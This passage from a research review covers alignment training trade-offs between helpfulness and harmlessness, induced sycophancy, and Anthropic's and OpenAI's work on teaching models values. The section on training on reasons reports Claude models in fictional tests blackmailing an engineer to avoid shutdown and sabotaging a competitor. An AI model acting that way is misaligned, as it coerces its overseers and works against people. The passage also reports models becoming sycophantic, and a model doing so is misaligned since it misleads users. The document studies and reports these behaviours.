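| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
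| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Harmlessness persisted through later helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF but weakened on HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the difference to a much stronger harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF, where training shifted the average margin about 15 times as much as on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty reinforced each other.

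Training order seems to have little effect on the final scores, although the paper concludes that the effect of later training depends partly on the order. No objective ended more than four points higher in one order than in the other, and on HH-RLHF, harmlessness finished at about 60% whether it came first or last. Most of the loss in scores therefore seems to come from fitting two conflicting objectives into one model, and a developer can't avoid it just by training for safety last.

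Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict on HH-RLHF. Training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness score to 41.1%. Yet the gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles during the second stage, so there is little support for the idea that each update directly undoes the last. Bhandari and colleagues suspect more indirect drift, but they measured only the small set of added parameters they trained. They also scored fixed responses instead of having the models generate new ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would comply with a harmful request.

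Mixing the objectives in one training run may work better than training on them in any sequence. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled a Llama 3 model's own responses to safety and helpfulness prompts. They marked the best safe response as chosen and the worst unsafe one as rejected. If no response was unsafe, they marked the worst safe one as rejected.

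| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO for safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for one objective, then the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| DPO for both at once | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

The ranges cover 16, 32 and 64 samples per prompt. Training on both objectives at once gave similar safety and a win rate 8 to 19 points higher, though still well below that of helpfulness training alone. But developers then have to keep the older safety data and train on it again whenever they add something new.

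Sampling more responses didn't remove the remaining trade-off. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the prompts, because over 30% of the model's responses to the safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score. A direct request for help with a crime leaves few ways to respond both safely and helpfully. They rewrote such prompts so that each also contained a legitimate request, which raised the average score by 4.6% when they trained on both objectives together.

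### A small dataset to hold back side effects

Developers often have plenty of data for a new task but only a little for alignment. One group of researchers tested whether alignment data, at less than a quarter of the training set, could stop the task data from changing a model's behaviour outside that task. They called this goal selective generalisation.

In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The training data contained no sycophancy, but the trained model became more likely to confirm wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The alignment data consisted of conversations in which the assistant corrected a user's mistake about a capital city. In another experiment, Qwen3 8B was trained to give bad medical advice, and about 300 examples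 of good behaviour were meant to keep it from misbehaving on other subjects.

Simply mixing in the alignment data failed in both experiments. The models learned to behave well on that data without becoming reliably better elsewhere. Giving it enough extra weight to prevent the side effect made the models worse at the task. Of the seven methods tested, the best trade-off came from a KL penalty on the alignment data:

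loss = task loss + β · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The KL penalty trains the new model to respond to the alignment data as the starting model would have, rather than to imitate the responses in the dataset. This was an advantage here because the good-behaviour examples came from a preference dataset, and some of the chosen responses were good only in comparison with the rejected ones, as in HH-RLHF. A KL penalty can therefore tolerate flawed examples, but it can only preserve good behaviour that the starting model already has.

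The subject of the alignment data also mattered. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject; corrections about capital cities didn't. The same pattern appeared in a toy task, where a model learned a rule for assigning colours to points, with a trigger word in each prompt. Reversing the rule for trigger words about positive emotions made the model fail completely on every other category of trigger word. Adding examples with one word from another category protected little beyond that word, while using five words from the category also helped with other words.

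These experiments used SFT for the task data, and the sycophancy results varied a lot between runs. They are still relevant to off-target data because every answer in the mathematics dataset was correct. The developer would have had no bad labels to fix, so finding the problem would have required noticing what the dataset lacked.

### Training on reasons

It is hard to supply more of the right data when nobody can list every situation a model will face. Anthropic tried to get more from each example by including the reasons for good behaviour. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of this kind.

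| Data added in SFT | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The assistant behaved well in every example in both of the smaller dilemma datasets. In the dataset that produced better results, the responses also explained the assistant's values, because the researchers added instructions that encouraged this and removed them before training. The pattern was similar when all the datasets were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

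The advice data was much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and it gave the best overall score on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. This makes it a risky repair, because it removes the test failures that would warn developers but leaves most of the problem in place.

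Nearly all of the improvement from the advice data came from the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. This supports the idea that the quality of the explanation matters more than the subject. However, a rewrite can also change the recommendation and tone, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their results.

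Models blackmailed less often after training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Most of this evidence concerns gaps in training data and only suggests an approach to off-target data. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to safety training that was almost entirely ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own, rather than to the labels. But the trained model did worse when they chose examples by the score of the preference model used in RLHF than when a language model judge chose them. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in tool-use situations, so using it to clean a dataset could have added errors.

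Explaining the target to a model might help when labels are ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. If a set of labels fits both "decline harmful requests" and "appear confused", training a model on the specification first might lead it to the intended rule. Nobody has yet shown this with a preference dataset that contains a known share of off-target pairs.

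### A specification built on values

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that as its models get smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

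The revised Spec states the target for OpenAI's models. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 based on Reuters, says that current models don't yet fully meet it and that the company is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles.

Broad values could make labels more consistent if they settle conflicts between narrow rules, such as those Zhang and colleagues found in the 2025 version, but they could also leave more to each annotator's judgement. Which happens depends largely on the worked examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Annotators and language model judges need the most help with those cases, because that is where they disagree about which response to mark as chosen.
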